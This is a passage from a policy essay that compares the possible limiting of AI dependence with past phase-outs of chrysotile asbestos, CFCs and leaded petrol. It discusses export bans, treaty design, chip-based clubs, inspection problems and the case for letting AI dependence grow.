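Brazil kept exporting chrysotile after its Supreme Court banned it at home. A state could likewise forbid AI in its own schools or courts while its companies sold the same systems abroad. In one respect, this would be easier to reverse than selling asbestos roofing, because the exporter could switch off an online service. But importing countries could guard against a shutoff by downloading open-weight models.

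Barnett and colleagues add that people evade export bans. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and gave up within five years, as the software spread over the internet. In both cases, though, foreigners badly wanted what the exporting country was trying to keep from them. An exporter that helped another country enforce its own restrictions would have that government's cooperation. The Rotterdam Convention's consent procedure is meant to provide this kind of help.

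### Lessons for the design of an agreement

The chrysotile deadlock is a strong argument against letting one country block a decision. Limits on AI would need frequent changes because better methods would keep making old ones too loose. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power should tighten over time. Governments could agree at the start that a large majority may tighten them. But an outvoted country can leave, and an agreement without the United States or China would not cover most of the leading developers. Majority voting is therefore most useful for technical adjustments that the main powers already accept in principle.

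An agreement can also start without every country. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, members restricted trade with non-members. Anomaly explains that these penalties took effect once enough countries had signed, which made staying out expensive and reassured members that others would do their share. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the trade rules prevented companies from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders.

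An AI club could sell advanced chips only to members. This would be effective against a country that needs foreign chips, but not for long against one that can make its own, as China is trying to do. Anomaly also warns against giving the Montreal Protocol's design too much credit, because CFCs, unlike fossil fuels, had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. If AI is more like fossil fuels, trade penalties would have to be much harsher to have the same effect, and would also hurt the countries imposing them.

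Theory suggests that without such penalties few countries would join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) recounts a result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) that if countries are identical, and costs and benefits follow a common mathematical form, at most four will stay in a voluntary agreement, however many countries exist. In a later model where countries differ, as they do in reality, large groups hold together only by including members that contribute little.

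Four or five members might still be enough for AI. An agreement among the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would cover nearly all the most advanced chips, and could matter more than a treaty signed by 150 other governments. Its members would be strongly tempted to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. By this measure, an agreement that left all members equally far from a dangerous system would be more stable than one that let them stop just short of it.

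Cheating was a minor problem with leaded petrol, and the UN campaign relied mainly on letters from governments. An AI agreement would need inspectors, and Carlsmith describes why governments might not trust them. To approve a new model as safe, an international body would have to see how it worked, and its staff might pass those secrets to a rival country. Finding every hidden project would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself". He also fears that enforcement could concentrate power in one country or coalition, a risk that testing petrol for lead did not carry.

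Late movers usually need help more than pressure. Low-cost advice and testing from the UN campaign probably helped African governments give up leaded petrol sooner. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits that treaty's success to the principles of equity, flexibility and accountability. Countries that gave up asbestos late could use substitutes that others had already developed. With AI, being late could be a disadvantage, because a country that uses AI instead of training enough doctors will have no older way of working to return to. The most useful help would therefore be paying for that training before the country becomes dependent.

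Producing regions need help too. Canada offered its former asbestos region money, but Brazil's judges specified no amount for Minaçu. The AI industry is too large for anyone to compensate in full. American spending on AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, nearly three thousand times the yearly value of Russia's chrysotile exports. Governments could afford to help the builders and technicians who lost their jobs, but not to compensate the investors, who would probably lobby hardest against a halt.

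### The case for letting dependence grow

Some people think the world should not try to halt AI dependence. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives, and argue that these benefits "will likely far exceed the costs". Their company would profit from automation, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. They say much less about who would own the wealth once employers no longer needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would then lose the influence that lets them claim a share.

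Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), which concludes that people alive today would usually gain from a pause of a few years at most. The analysis considers only those people. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now living only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first years of a pause would easily achieve this, and that counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting.

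That calculation concerns superintelligence. The benefits of today's AI are more modest, but they are still a reason not to treat AI like lead. Drivers lost almost nothing when refiners removed lead from petrol, whereas a patient could lose a great deal without AI if only the software would have spotted their cancer. Dependence is also not a harm in itself, since people depend on electricity and clean water and hardly anyone wants to reverse that.

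Dependence on AI becomes more dangerous when it is hard to undo. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans can stop using it as long as some of its doctors still know how to read them. If medical schools stop teaching the skill, a later government that wants to give up the software will first have to find people who can teach doctors to read scans.
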